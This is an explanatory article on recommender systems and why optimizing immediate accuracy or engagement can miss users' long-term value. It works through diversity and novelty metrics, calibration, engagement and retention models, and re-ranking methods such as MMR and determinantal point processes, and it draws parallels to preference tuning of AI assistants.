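# What recommender systems learned about diversity, exploration and long-term value, and what carries over to AI assistants

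## What recommenders optimize, and what else they are judged by

A recommender system is software that chooses which items from a catalogue of existing items to show a particular user. Shops use recommenders to suggest products, streaming services to suggest films and songs, and social networks to fill feeds. The field grew out of information filtering. GroupLens, an early system from 1994, predicted which postings in online discussion groups a reader would like. Researchers have mostly judged recommenders by how well they predict, and much of the later research has tried to work out what else makes a recommender good.

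### From catalogue to slate

A large catalogue holds far more items than a system can score carefully at every visit, so platforms usually begin with candidate generation, a quick first pass that cuts the catalogue to some hundreds of plausible items. A ranking model then predicts how this user would respond to each candidate, such as the star rating, the chance of a click or the minutes of viewing. Finally, the system assembles the slate, the set or ordered list of items that the user sees at one time. The simplest method is to sort the candidates by predicted response and keep the top few. Adomavicius and Kwon (2011), in *Maximizing Aggregate Recommendation Diversity*, call this the standard ranking approach. Designers can do more than sort at this stage. Ziegler, McNee and colleagues (2005), in *Improving Recommendation Lists Through Topic Diversification*, ranked 50 books for each reader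 to fill a list of ten, so they could pass over some high-scoring books in favour of different ones.

The predictions come largely from other people's behaviour. In collaborative filtering, the most common family of methods, the system compares users or items by their rating histories. In the item-based version that Ziegler and colleagues describe, two items are similar if the people who rate one tend to rate the other, and to rate it alike. The predicted rating of a new item *b* is then an average of the user's own past ratings *r(e)*, weighted by the similarity *s(b,e)* between *b* and each item *e* that the user has rated:

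$$\hat{r}(b) = \frac{\sum_e s(b,e)\, r(e)}{\sum_e |s(b,e)|}$$

Suppose ratings run from −1 to +1, and a user gave one film +1 and another −0.5. If a third film has similarity 0.8 to the film the user liked and 0.4 to the other, its predicted rating is (0.8 × 1 − 0.4 × 0.5) / 1.2 = 0.5. The calculation doesn't use plot, cast or genre. Matrix factorization, a later and usually more accurate method, fits a short list of numbers to each user and each item. It predicts a rating by multiplying the user's list and the item's list entry by entry and adding up the products.

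Ratings can be explicit, as when a user awards stars, or implicit, as when the system treats a purchase as a sign of approval. Implicit signals are easier to collect but noisier. Either way, the platform logs what users did with their slates and trains the next version of the model on the log, so the model's recommendations influence its later training data. A collaborative filter cannot recommend a film that nobody has watched yet, however much people would enjoy it, because the log has no data on it. Fleder and Hosanagar (2008) modeled this feedback loop with two products in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*. Without recommendations, customers buy the first product 90% of the time. The recommender suggests whichever product has sold more, and customers take the suggestion a quarter of the time and otherwise choose as before. The first product's share then settles at 0.9 × 0.75 +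 0.25, or about 93%, and the three-point gain comes entirely from its existing lead.

### How accuracy became the target

The easiest way to compare two recommenders requires no live users. Researchers hide some of the ratings in an old dataset, have each system predict them, and measure the error. In the early years they usually used mean absolute error, the average gap between predicted and actual ratings. The Netflix Prize made a related measure famous: root mean squared error, which squares each gap before averaging, so that large misses weigh more. Netflix offered one million dollars for a better recommendation engine, and according to a piece in Communications of the ACM, "better" meant a 10% cut in this error. *A survey on multi-objective recommender systems* (Jannach and Abdollahpouri, 2023) notes that Netflix never put the winning entry into production.

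In a 2012 introduction to a workshop on evaluation, Amatriain, Castells and colleagues wrote that rating error was still by far the dominant offline test. They objected that users receive lists of items, not rating values, so a test should look at which items the system selected. Ranking measures such as precision and recall do that. Precision is the share of listed items that the user likes, and recall is the share of all the items the user likes that are on the list.

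Ranking measures have their own weakness, because the hidden data record what people found without the new system's help. Zhou, Kuscsik and colleagues (2008), in *Solving the apparent diversity-accuracy dilemma of recommender systems*, removed a random tenth of the links between users and items from three datasets (films, music and web bookmarks) and measured how well several algorithms recovered them. An algorithm that offered everyone the most popular items they did not yet have beat one that favoured obscure items. When the researchers removed only links to unpopular items, the order reversed. A system can therefore score well on accuracy partly by recommending whatever is already popular.

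In *Being accurate is not enough*, McNee, Riedl and Konstan (2006) argued that the field's narrow focus on accuracy had been misguided and even harmful, because the recommendations that score best are sometimes not the ones users find most useful. They wanted researchers to evaluate whole lists instead of single items, and to consider qualities such as serendipity. They called their arguments informal, but Jannach and Abdollahpouri offer a concrete example, a Star Wars fan whose recommender suggests the new Star Wars sequel. The predicted rating may be almost exactly right and the recommendation almost worthless, since the fan already knows about the film. A recommendation's usefulness depends on what changes because the system showed it, which an accuracy score doesn't measure.

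A list can also fail when every item is a good suggestion. Ziegler and colleagues observed that Amazon customers who had bought many of Hermann Hesse's books might see only Hesse books in their top five recommendations. Each book suits the reader, but the fifth adds little for someone who also enjoys historical novels and travel writing. The researchers reported that readers could be more satisfied with a diversified list even though its average accuracy was lower.

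These criticisms changed how researchers talked about recommenders more than how they studied them. Jannach and Abdollahpouri found that a large fraction of published work still looked only at accuracy or a few related measures. Hong, Wu and colleagues found the same emphasis in research on recommenders built with generative models (*Multi-Objective Recommendation in the Era of Generative AI*, 2025).

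### Measures beyond accuracy

The other qualities have no settled definitions. Han and Yamana (2017), in *A Survey on Recommendation Methods Beyond Accuracy*, reviewed 72 papers and found that the same words were used for different things, and that some papers used "coverage" where others used "diversity". The definitions below are common ones.

**Intra-list diversity** is the average dissimilarity between pairs of items in one slate. For a slate of *n* items, with a dissimilarity *d(i,j)* between 0 and 1 for each pair,

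$$\text{ILD} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} d(i,j)$$

The designer has to choose *d*, and the choice matters a good deal. *d* might be based on genre labels, authors, a shop's product categories or records of who bought what.

**Novelty** is how unfamiliar an item is, to a particular user or to users in general. Zhou and colleagues measure the general kind as $-\log_2 p(i)$, where *p(i)* is the share of users who already have item *i*, so halving that share adds one bit of novelty.

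Take five films that a system might offer the Star Wars fan, with invented audience figures:

| Film | Kind | Share of users who have seen it | Novelty (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Empire Strikes Back* | Star Wars | 1/2 | 1 |
| *Return of the Jedi* | Star Wars | 1/2 | 1 |
| *Alien* | other science fiction | 1/4 | 2 |
| *Some Like It Hot* | comedy | 1/8 | 3 |
| *Man on Wire* | documentary | 1/32 | 5 |

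The list's novelty is the average of the last column, 12/5 = 2.4 bits. For diversity, let *d* be 0 for two films from the same series, 0.5 for two from the same genre and 1 otherwise. Five films make ten pairs. The two Star Wars films are at distance 0 from each other and each 0.5 from *Alien*, and the other seven pairs are at distance 1. The distances add up to 8, so the intra-list diversity is 8/10 = 0.8, compared with 0 for a list of five Star Wars films.

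Neither number means much outside its own setting. In the Netflix data of Zhou and colleagues, the 20 most popular films each reached 31.7% of users on average, and a film with that audience has a novelty of about 1.7 bits. On the bookmarking site Delicious, the top 20 links each reached only 5.6%, or about 4.2 bits, so even the most popular links there score as more novel than the most popular films on Netflix. Diversity scores also depend on the formula, which readers have to check before comparing figures across papers. Ziegler and colleagues add up similarities instead of averaging dissimilarities; with similarity as 1 − *d*, the five films score 2, and a higher number means less diversity. Han and Yamana give a version that divides by *n*² and so counts each film's zero distance from itself, which turns 0.8 into 0.64.

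*Rank and Relevance in Novelty and Diversity Metrics for Recommender Systems* (Vargas and Castells, 2011) raises a more serious objection. Shuffling the five films leaves both scores unchanged, but a user who looks only at the first two may see two Star Wars films and no diversity. Padding a list with films the user dislikes doesn't help either. Vargas and Castells therefore weight each item's novelty by the probability that the user will notice and want it.

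Popularity is also a poor guide to what a particular person knows. For a single user, Han and Yamana describe a measure that averages the dissimilarity between the recommended items and those the user has already used. By that measure, *Some Like It Hot* is far from the fan's history, although the film is famous.

**Serendipity** is the quality of an item that is both unexpected and welcome. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ge, Delgado-Battenfeld and Jannach, 2010) measures it by comparing the system with a simple predictor. Items that the predictor would not have suggested count as unexpected, and serendipity is the fraction of those items that the user finds useful. Suppose a plain list of popular science fiction would have contained the first three films but not the comedy or the documentary. If the fan enjoys only the documentary, the score is 1/2. The score depends on which simple predictor is chosen,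 and a list with only one unexpected item scores a perfect 1 if the user finds that item useful. Still, the measure captures a difference that the others miss. The paper gives the example of a fan of action films. An unknown action film is novel to this viewer, and a comedy that action fans often like makes the list more diverse, but neither is necessarily a surprise. A documentary that the viewer would never have looked for but enjoys is serendipitous.

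**Coverage** can mean prediction coverage, the fraction of catalogue items for which the system can make a prediction, or catalogue coverage, the fraction that appear in anyone's recommendations during some period. For example, a system may be able to score every film in its catalogue but recommend only the same two hundred.

### Variety for one user and variety for everyone

Individual diversity is how varied the items are that one user consumes, and aggregate diversity is how varied consumption is across all users taken together. Researchers often measure the aggregate kind on what the system shows. Adomavicius and Kwon count the distinct items in all users' top-*N* lists, $|\bigcup_u L_N(u)|$. Fleder and Hosanagar look at sales and use the Gini coefficient, familiar from studies of income inequality:

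$$G = 1 - 2\int_0^1 L(x)\,dx$$

Here *L(x)* is the share of sales that comes from the least-selling fraction *x* of products. *G* is 0 when all products sell equally and approaches 1 when a few account for nearly all sales. The two approaches can give different results, since a shop may display thousands of titles while its customers still buy only ten.

Individual and aggregate diversity can move in opposite directions. Imagine four people who each watch two films a week from a favourite genre, with no overlap between them. They watch eight different films in total, and each person's diversity is 0.5, using the distances from the earlier example. A recommender then leads each of them to swap one film for the same hit musical, a genre none of them usually watches. Each person's diversity doubles to 1, but the number of different films drops from eight to five, and the musical takes half of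 all viewings. Fleder and Hosanagar found this pattern in their model and explained that a recommender can push every person towards something new while pushing similar people towards the same new thing. Users can therefore be right that the system broadened their taste, even as sales concentrate on fewer titles.

Aggregate diversity can also rise while individual diversity falls, as it would if each of the four saw more and more items from a different obscure niche. People usually fear this fall in individual diversity when they speak of a filter bubble, the supposed narrowing of what a person sees because a system keeps recommending what that person already likes.

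### Preference tuning and the common problem

AI assistants such as ChatGPT run on language models, which first learn to predict text from a very large body of writing. Developers then apply preference tuning. People read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. From many such choices a second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score *r*, commonly on the assumption that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability

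$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Under this formula, an answer that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of winning the comparison. Further training adjusts the language model so that its answers score highly. Some methods skip the reward model and train on the comparisons directly, with much the same aim.

The reward model works much like the ranking model in a recommender. It predicts an immediate human response, and the rest of the system works to raise that prediction. In both cases the response is a proxy for a value that nobody has observed yet. A click is weak evidence that an article was worth reading, and a rater who prefers an answer on first reading usually cannot know whether its advice will work. *Multi-Objective Recommender Systems* (Jannach, 2022) describes how the response and the value might diverge in recommenders. Clickbait headlines raise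 click rates until readers stop trusting the suggestions. Songs by familiar artists keep listeners from pressing "skip", but the listeners discover nothing and may eventually leave. Jannach presents these as plausible cases, not measurements, and adds that most academic studies could not reveal such effects because they test a system once, on a fixed dataset.

Language models tend to give less varied answers after preference tuning, somewhat like the all-Hesse book list. The comparison is limited because a recommender chooses among existing items and usually shows several, whereas an assistant writes its answer and usually gives one. The formula for intra-list diversity is undefined at *n* = 1 because there are no pairs to compare. Recommender researchers responded to the shortcomings of accuracy by diversifying lists, exploring (showing items of uncertain value in order to learn about them)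 and looking for signs of value that take weeks or months to appear. The question is which of their lessons hold for a system that produces a single new answer, and which depend on having a list.

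## Mathematical models of why the immediate score misleads

Nobody can observe exactly how much a recommendation was worth to a real user, so it is hard to tell how poorly a prediction of clicks or ratings reflects that value. In a mathematical model, the researcher decides what users value and can calculate what they lose when a system maximizes something else. Each group of models below isolates one mistake: adding up the value of items the user has no time for, treating behaviour as preference, or measuring before users have had time to leave.

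### When the user can watch only one film

Peng, Raghavan and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations*, start from a consumption constraint, the fact that a user can use only one or a few of the items shown. A person picks one film for the evening, and a recruiter can interview only a handful of candidates. In their model, items come in types, such as romance and action, and on any occasion the user wants exactly one type. Type *t* is the wanted one with probability *p<sub>t</sub>*. An item of the wrong type is worth nothing. An item of the right type has a random value, and the system knows the distribution of values but not the value of any particular item. The system shows *n* items and the user benefits from the *k* that turn out best, so the ideal slate is

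$$S_{n,k} = \arg\max_{|S|=n} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\text{sum of the } k \text{ highest values in } S\right]$$

If *k* = *n*, the user benefits from everything on the slate, and the expected total is the sum of the items' separate expected values. The system can then score items one at a time and fill the slate with the type the user most likely wants, which scores well on standard accuracy measures. If *k* is small, each additional item of the same type adds less value. A second romance helps if the first disappoints, but a twentieth will rarely be better than the best of the other nineteen.

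Suppose a recommender shows ten films to a user who wants romance with probability 0.7 and action with probability 0.3. Films in the genre the user wants have values drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1 (most are middling and a few are very good), and the others are worth nothing. If the slate is scored by the sum of its films' expected values, ten romances score 0.7 × 10 = 7.0, while seven romances and three action films score 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 3 = 5.8. But if the user will watch only the best film in the genre they want, the mixed slate scores higher. The expected value of the best of *a* exponential draws is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*a*, which is 2.93 for ten draws, 2.59 for seven and 1.83 for three. Ten romances are then worth 0.7 × 2.93 = 2.05, and the mixed slate is worth 0.7 × 2.59 + 0.3 × 1.83, or about 2.37.

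Filling the slate one film at a time shows where the gain comes from. The *a*-th romance raises the expected value of the best film by 0.7/*a*, and the *a*-th action film raises it by 0.3/*a*. The first two slots go to romances, which add 0.70 and 0.35. A third romance would add only 0.23, so the first action film, at 0.30, takes the next slot. By the time the slate holds seven romances and three action films, the last of each has added 0.1, and an eighth romance would add less than 0.09. (With a single slot there is nothing to balance, and the system shows a romance.)

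This works only when the constraint is fairly tight. Under the same assumptions, seven romances and three action films is still the best split if the user can watch two or three of the ten films. If the user can watch four, the best slate has nine romances and one action film, and if the user can watch five or more, it has only romances.

### Calibration, and how much diversity is best

The seven-to-three split also meets a standard that Steck (2018) had proposed for a different reason in *Calibrated Recommendations*. Steck, a researcher at Netflix, argued that someone who has watched 70 romances and 30 action films should get a list with about the same proportions, which he called a calibrated list. Training for accuracy does not produce such a list, because a system that knows only this user's genre shares will be right 70% of the time if it always guesses romance, but 58% of the time (0.7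 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) if it guesses each genre in proportion.

Knowing more about individual films may not help. In MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, Steck found that the top film in a genre was about 2.1 times as likely to be watched as the tenth. This user chooses romance with probability 0.7 and action with probability 0.3, so romance is 2.33 times as likely. If the top film in each genre gets the same share of that genre's viewing, the tenth romance still outranks the best action film.

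Steck measures miscalibration by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the genre shares *p(g)* in the user's history and the shares *q(g)* in the list:

$$C = \sum_g p(g) \log \frac{p(g)}{q(g)}$$

Steck smooths *q* slightly, because a missing genre would otherwise make the score infinite. For the 70/30 user, a seven-to-three list scores 0, eight-to-two scores 0.03 and ten-to-nothing scores 1.13, so the measure penalizes dropping an interest far more than reducing it. To calibrate a list, he re-ranks the candidates to maximize (1 − λ) times their total predicted score minus λ times *C*. On MovieLens, setting λ to 0.5 cut the average miscalibration of the top ten from 0.677 to 0.274, while recall fell only from 0.209 to 0.199. At λ = 0.99, recall fell to 0.090, a large loss by this metric, though recall does not measure the quality of the one film the user ends up watching.

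Steck expected calibration to reduce accuracy and defended it as fair to a user's lesser interests. In Peng and colleagues' example, calibration needs no such defence because the calibrated slate gives the user a better film. But that result depends on the exponential distribution. With other distributions, the best slate may be more or less mixed than the user's history. The table shows the romance share that a long slate approaches when the user can watch only a small, fixed number of films. It also shows how much better the best romance is when the system offers twenty instead of ten, which explains that share.

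| Values of films of the wanted type | Gain in the best film, from 10 to 20 | Best share of romance |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfying or not (40% chance each) | under 1% | 50% |
| Uniform, with a fixed maximum | 5% | 60% |
| Exponential | 23% | 70% |
| Heavy-tailed (Pareto, α = 2) | 41% | 84% |

In a heavy-tailed distribution, a few items are worth far more than the rest, and a larger sample keeps turning up better ones. One more romance might be the user's favourite film of the decade, so it makes sense to keep adding films from the likelier genre. When values have a ceiling, a handful of romances will probably include one close to the maximum, and the remaining slots are better used for action films in case the user wants one.

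The shares follow from a short calculation. Suppose the *a*-th item of a type adds roughly $a^{-s}$ to the value of the best one. At the best split, one more item of either type is worth the same, so $p_1 a_1^{-s} = p_2 a_2^{-s}$ and

$$\frac{a_1}{a_2} = \left(\frac{p_1}{p_2}\right)^{1/s}$$

For uniform values, *s* is 2, which takes the square root of the odds. For exponential values, *s* is 1, which gives proportionality. For the Pareto case, *s* is 1/2, which squares the odds.

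Short slates can differ a lot from these limits. If each film has a 40% chance of satisfying the user, and the user wants comedy nine times out of ten, the first five slots should all go to comedies, even though each genre's ideal share approaches one half as the slate grows. Users are also harder to satisfy with some types than with others. Peng and colleagues point to grocery shops, which sell more milk than ice cream but give ice cream more shelf space. Nearly any milk will satisfy a shopper who wants milk, but shoppers who want ice cream are pickier.

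Peng and colleagues show that the list with the best accuracy score may serve a user badly even if the user has no liking for variety in itself. They assume that each item belongs to one type. They also prove that any degree of diversity, from an even split to almost none, is optimal for some distribution of values. A platform seldom knows which distribution it faces, so a designer can't use the model to decide how varied a slate should be.

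Another weakness of calibration is that it reproduces a user's past tastes. Steck warned that it could keep users inside a filter bubble and suggested blending in some genres they had never watched. In *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025), a survey of 53 papers, Corrêa da Silva and Jannach add that users may no longer have their old preferences. They also note that calibration can even reduce diversity for someone whose history contains a single interest.

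*The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) extends the one-choice idea to repeated visits. In its model, a platform shows two items on each visit and maximizes engagement, the observed behaviour that platforms use as a sign of value, measured here as the share of visits on which the user picks something. Popular items have a base value of 1 for everyone. Niche items are worth a great deal to a small group of fans and −1 to everyone else. If fans make up 5% of users, for instance, each fan values niche items at 19. Users shown two popular items pick something on 84% of visits, so finding a fan can raise that figure by at most 16 percentage points, however much the fan values niche items. When fans are rare enough, the policy that maximizes engagement never shows a niche item.

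Besbes and colleagues compare this with a policy that pairs one popular item with one niche item until it has learned enough about the user. For a platform that gives each visit 90% of the weight of the one before, the mixed policy raises utility by 51% and lowers engagement by 1.2%. Engagement falls only slightly because users who dislike the niche item can still choose the popular one. The 51% is not a forecast, because the researchers fix the average value of niche items at zero, so the rarer the fans are, the more each of them gains.

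### When people do what they would rather not

The models so far assume that users always pick what is best for them. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) drop that assumption in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They compare a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and kindly refills it, when the guest was hoping the host would move the bowl away. The platform in their model has no advertising to sell and its only goal is to make its users happy, but it still goes wrong because it can observe only what they do.

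Kleinberg and colleagues model a user with an impulsive self and a reflective self, who goes through a feed item by item. They treat the reflective self's judgement as the user's real interest. Each item is worth $\bar{v}$ on average to the reflective self, but takes time the user could have spent on something else worth *W*. After each item, the reflective self wants more with probability *q*. Otherwise it has had enough, and further items are worth nothing to it. However, with probability *p*, an item appeals to the impulsive self, which moves on to the next one before the reflective self can intervene. The paper calls *p* the "moreishness" of the content.

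A session therefore has a wanted part, with an average length of 1/(1 − *q*) items, and an unwanted part, with an average length of *p*/(1 − *p*). The expected session length *T* and utility *S* are

$$\mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[S] = \frac{\bar{v}-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

as long as the utility is not negative. If it would be, the user stays away and both are zero. With $\bar{v}$ = 3, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.5, more moreish content has these effects:

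| Moreishness *p* | Items per session | Utility to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| above 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

A platform that tracked session length would see steady improvement up to six items and then suddenly lose the user. The reflective self has little control once a session is under way, but it decides whether to open the app, and it expects the session to run on. The user keeps coming as long as a visit is worth something on balance, and beyond that point can only quit altogether. Maximizing engagement therefore brings the platform to the point where the user gains nothing from visiting.

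Longer sessions can also come with higher utility. Suppose *p* is 0 and better content raises *q* from 0.5 to 0.6. Sessions lengthen from 2 items to 2.5, and utility rises from 4 to 5. If the platform instead keeps *q* at 0.5 and raises *p* to one third, sessions again lengthen to 2.5 but utility falls to 3.5, so a platform that measures only session length cannot distinguish the two changes.

Moreishness is not always harmful, because gripping content may also be better. If $\bar{v}$ rises with moreishness as 3 + *p*, utility rises until *p* is about 0.29 and then falls. Engagement can also mislead when no impulse is involved. A tutorial series that people follow for five instalments worth 1.5 each gives them 2.5 units of utility, compared with 4 from two items worth 3 each. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the most engaging content is worse for the user than the best available,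 it is either more moreish or holds the user's interest for longer at a lower value per item. They also prove that if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximizing engagement comes close to maximizing utility.

In a version where users choose from several previews, a longer slate gives the reflective self a better choice, but it also makes it more likely that a preview attracts the impulsive self before the reflective self chooses, an effect that the model of Peng and colleagues leaves out. If each preview has a 10% chance of attracting the impulsive self, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten will. The slate that maximizes engagement therefore tends to be longer than the one that is best for the user, although Kleinberg and colleagues also construct a case where it is shorter.

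Recommending what users would endorse on reflection can fail because they may choose something more tempting instead. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) gives the example of a Netflix subscriber, one of the three researchers, who ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD and returned it unwatched four months later. In the paper's model, each item has an enrichment value and a temptation value, and the user picks whichever option, on or off the platform, has the highest weighted average of the two. Suppose a user weights them equally. A documentary offers enrichment of 8 and temptation of 1, a thriller offers 5 and 7, and scrolling through another app offers 1 and 9. The averages are 4.5, 6 and 5. If the platform recommends the documentary, the user scrolls through the other app instead and gets enrichment of 1. If it recommends the thriller, the user watches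 it and gets 5.

The right recommendation depends on what else the user could be doing. If the same user ought to be revising for an exam (enrichment 9, temptation 2, average 5.5), the thriller does harm and the platform would do better to recommend nothing. To separate enrichment from temptation in real data, Anwar and colleagues assume that ratings reflect enrichment more than choices do, because people think harder when they rate.

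Users may also try to train the system by ignoring content they would rather not be shown. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) calculates how often they must do this. If unwanted content holds a user twice as long as wanted content, a system that maximizes time spent will switch to the wanted content only if the user ignores the unwanted content more than half the time.

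These models all assume that a user's real interest differs from what the user does, which is a judgement about people as well as a mathematical assumption. Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that a user's reflective self can predict how much a visit will be worth, and they leave out habit formation. Their results show that users who have long sessions may be happy or unhappy, but can't show which is true of a given platform, because *p* is hidden. To find out, they recommend surveying users and counting how many people visit at all. Later field studies tried both kinds of measure.

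### When the test ends before the users leave

Counting users has a difficulty of its own, because people leave slowly and platforms test quickly. The usual method is an A/B test, which assigns live users at random to two versions of a system. Ma (2024), in *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users*, studies what such a test can miss. Ma, who works at the review site Yelp, models a platform that the same number of new users join in every period. Each user then leaves for good at the end of a period with probability

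$$(1-q)(1-e)$$

where *q* is the quality of the recommendations and *e* stands for everything else that keeps a person on the platform, such as personality or free time. The system can tell two segments of users apart, and the existing algorithm serves one well (*q* = 3/4) and the other poorly (*q* = 1/4). It cannot see *e*, which is also either 3/4 or 1/4. Call these users sturdy and fragile.

Eventually departures balance arrivals and the population settles. Ma proves that the new algorithm then has more users than the old one if and only if its average quality is higher. But the test takes place before that point, on the mix of people that the old algorithm retained.

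Suppose that 40% of newcomers are well served but fragile, 40% are poorly served but sturdy, and the other two combinations make up 10% each. A new algorithm raises quality from 0.25 to 0.5 for the poorly served segment and lowers it from 0.75 to 0.66 for the well served one. In a one-period test, average quality rises from 0.56 to 0.60, but the share of users who leave also rises, from 16.5% to 16.8%, because fragile users react at once to slightly worse recommendations and many of them are in the segment where quality fell. In the long run, the new algorithm has 3% more users than the old one, because the sturdy users it now serves better stay for 8 periods on average instead of 5.3. A team that judged the test by departures would have rejected the new algorithm despite this long-run gain.

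The two measures can also agree and both be wrong. Ma simulates a platform where newcomers split equally among the four combinations, and a new algorithm raises quality from 0.25 to 0.4375 in the poorly served segment and lowers it from 0.75 to about 0.70 in the other:

| | Old algorithm | New, during the test | New, in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality | 0.625 | 0.637 | 0.611 |
| Users leaving per period | 14.1% | 13.6% | 14.6% |
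| Number of users (arrivals per period = 1) | 7.11 | rising | 6.86 |

The poorly served users come and go quickly, so the benefit to them appears almost at once. The loss falls mainly on the platform's most loyal users, who used to stay 16 periods on average and now stay about 13.5. Their chance of leaving in any given period rises only from 6.3% to 7.4%, which the gains elsewhere outweigh in the short run. The number of users stays above its old level until the seventh period.

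Ma offers no data from a real platform, and the doubly misleading result requires rather special conditions. In percentage terms, quality for the poorly served segment has to rise more than nine times as much as it falls for the other segment (in the simulation, it rises by 75% and falls by 6.25%). Ma also assumes that the flow of newcomers does not depend on quality. The model doesn't apply to services with a fixed membership, such as a company's internal tools, and it fits young, fast-growing platforms poorly. A platform that changes its algorithm every few weeks might never reach its long-run state. Ma suggests looking for evidence at companies where layoffs or a merger halted work on the recommender, leaving the system to move towards that state undisturbed.

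Running a test for many periods is seldom practical, so others have tried to predict later results from early ones. Simionato and Li (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing*, fit a decay curve to several cohorts of users within one short test. They use the curve to estimate both the eventual effect of a change and the total value gained or lost along the way. They designed the method for streaming platforms, where a change may look good at first and neutral later but still lower the total value because some users have left in the meantime.

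## Algorithms that diversify a ranked list

A real platform has less information than the model of Peng and colleagues. It has a predicted score for each candidate and some measure of how similar two candidates are. Mahajan, Palnitkar and colleagues, engineers at Meta, point out in *CAViaR* (2023) that most ranking models score one item at a time, so they cannot account for the other videos on the slate. Platforms therefore usually diversify after scoring, by re-ranking the candidates as Steck did for calibration.

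### Maximal marginal relevance

Carbonell and Goldstein proposed maximal marginal relevance (MMR) for search engines in 1998. A companion paper, Goldstein and Carbonell's *Summarization* (1998), describes a reporter who searches a news archive for airline disasters. The first result and the thirty-odd after it are all about the crash of TWA flight 800. They are all relevant, but the reporter may give up before reaching a result about another crash.

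MMR builds the list one item at a time. At each step it adds the candidate *i* with the highest value of

$$\lambda\, r_i - (1-\lambda) \max_{j \in S} s_{ij}$$

where *r<sub>i</sub>* is the candidate's relevance, *S* is the list so far, and *s<sub>ij</sub>* is the similarity between the candidate and an item already on the list. The weight λ runs from 0 to 1, and at λ = 1 the rule gives the ordinary ranking.

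Suppose reports A and B cover the same crash and report C covers another. Their relevance scores are 1.0, 0.95 and 0.8. A and B have a similarity of 0.9, and the other two pairs have a similarity of 0.1. A comes first because it is the most relevant. The scores for second place depend on λ:

| Candidate | λ = 0.7 | λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| B (same crash) | 0.7 × 0.95 − 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.395 | 0.9 × 0.95 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.765 |
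| C (other crash) | 0.7 × 0.8 − 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.53 | 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.71 |

With a weight of 0.7 on relevance, C takes second place, and with 0.9 the near-duplicate does. The order switches at about 0.84.

In one of Goldstein and Carbonell's searches, for news about Brazil's foreign debt, the ordinary ranking had the same story in eighth and ninth place. MMR with λ at 0.7 moved one copy up to sixth and the other down to nineteenth out of twenty. The researchers also asked five undergraduates to try both rankings, with λ at 0.5, without telling them how the two differed. Four of the five chose MMR for a final search. One planned to find a topic with MMR and then switch to the ordinary ranking for closely related articles. Five people are too few to establish much, as the paper acknowledges, but it recommends a similar sequence, starting with λ around 0.3, then refining the query and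 raising λ to about 0.7.

### Scoring the whole slate with a determinant

MMR compares a candidate only with the closest item already on the list. A determinantal point process (DPP) is a probability model over whole sets, and it favours sets of high-quality, mutually dissimilar items. Physicists first used DPPs to describe particles that repel one another. Chen, Zhang and Zhou (2017), in *Fast Greedy MAP Inference for Determinantal Point Process to Improve Recommendation Diversity*, build one from the same ingredients as MMR. They fill a table, called the kernel, with an entry for every pair of candidates,

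$$L_{ij} = r_i\, r_j\, s_{ij}$$

An item's similarity to itself is 1, so the entries on the diagonal are the squared quality scores. The probability of a slate *S* is proportional to the determinant of the part of the table that covers its items, written $\det(L_S)$. For two items, this is

$$r_i^2\, r_j^2\, (1 - s_{ij}^2)$$

For reports A and B, the determinant is 1 × 0.9025 × 0.19, or about 0.17. For A and C, it is 1 × 0.64 × 0.99, or about 0.63. The DPP is therefore 3.7 times as likely to select A and C as the near-duplicates A and B, even though B is more relevant than C.

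The determinant can also be understood geometrically by treating each item as an arrow whose length is its quality and whose direction represents its content, so that similar items point in similar directions. For two items, the determinant is the squared area of the parallelogram with their arrows as sides. For larger slates, it is a squared volume. The area or volume is largest when the arrows are long and point in very different directions.

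The determinant can therefore capture an item's redundancy with a combination of others, which MMR misses. Suppose a slate holds a pure comedy and a pure western, with a similarity of 0, and has one slot left. A comic western that mixes the two equally has a similarity of 0.71 to each. A musical comedy has a similarity of 0.71 to the comedy and 0 to the western. MMR gives both candidates the same penalty, because each one's highest similarity to a film already on the slate is 0.71. But if all three films on the final slate have a quality of 1, the determinant is 0.5 with the musical comedy and 0 with the comic western. The comic western's arrow lies in the plane of the other two, so it adds no volume.

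Averaging the pairwise distances can also hide the problem. Three films that each have a similarity of 0.47 to the other two have the same intra-list diversity as the comedy, the western and the comic western, but their determinant is 0.54. The determinant uses the same pairwise numbers as the average, but combines them so that an item adds nothing if the others together already account for all its features.

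A viewer may well disagree that a comic western adds nothing, and that result depends heavily on how many features the system records. *Maximizing Induced Cardinality Under a Determinantal Point Process* (Gillenwater, Kulesza and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which a film's only two features are its star rating and its box-office revenue. Each film is then an arrow in a plane, and three arrows in a plane enclose no volume, so every slate of three films has a determinant of 0. A critics' favourite, an Oscar winner and a summer blockbuster score no better together than three blockbusters.

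### Finding a good slate quickly

In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, the typical user had 735 candidate films for a slate of 20, which allows about 7 × 10<sup>38</sup> different slates. Finding the slate with the largest determinant is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Systems usually approximate it with greedy selection, starting with the highest-quality item and repeatedly adding the item that raises the determinant most.

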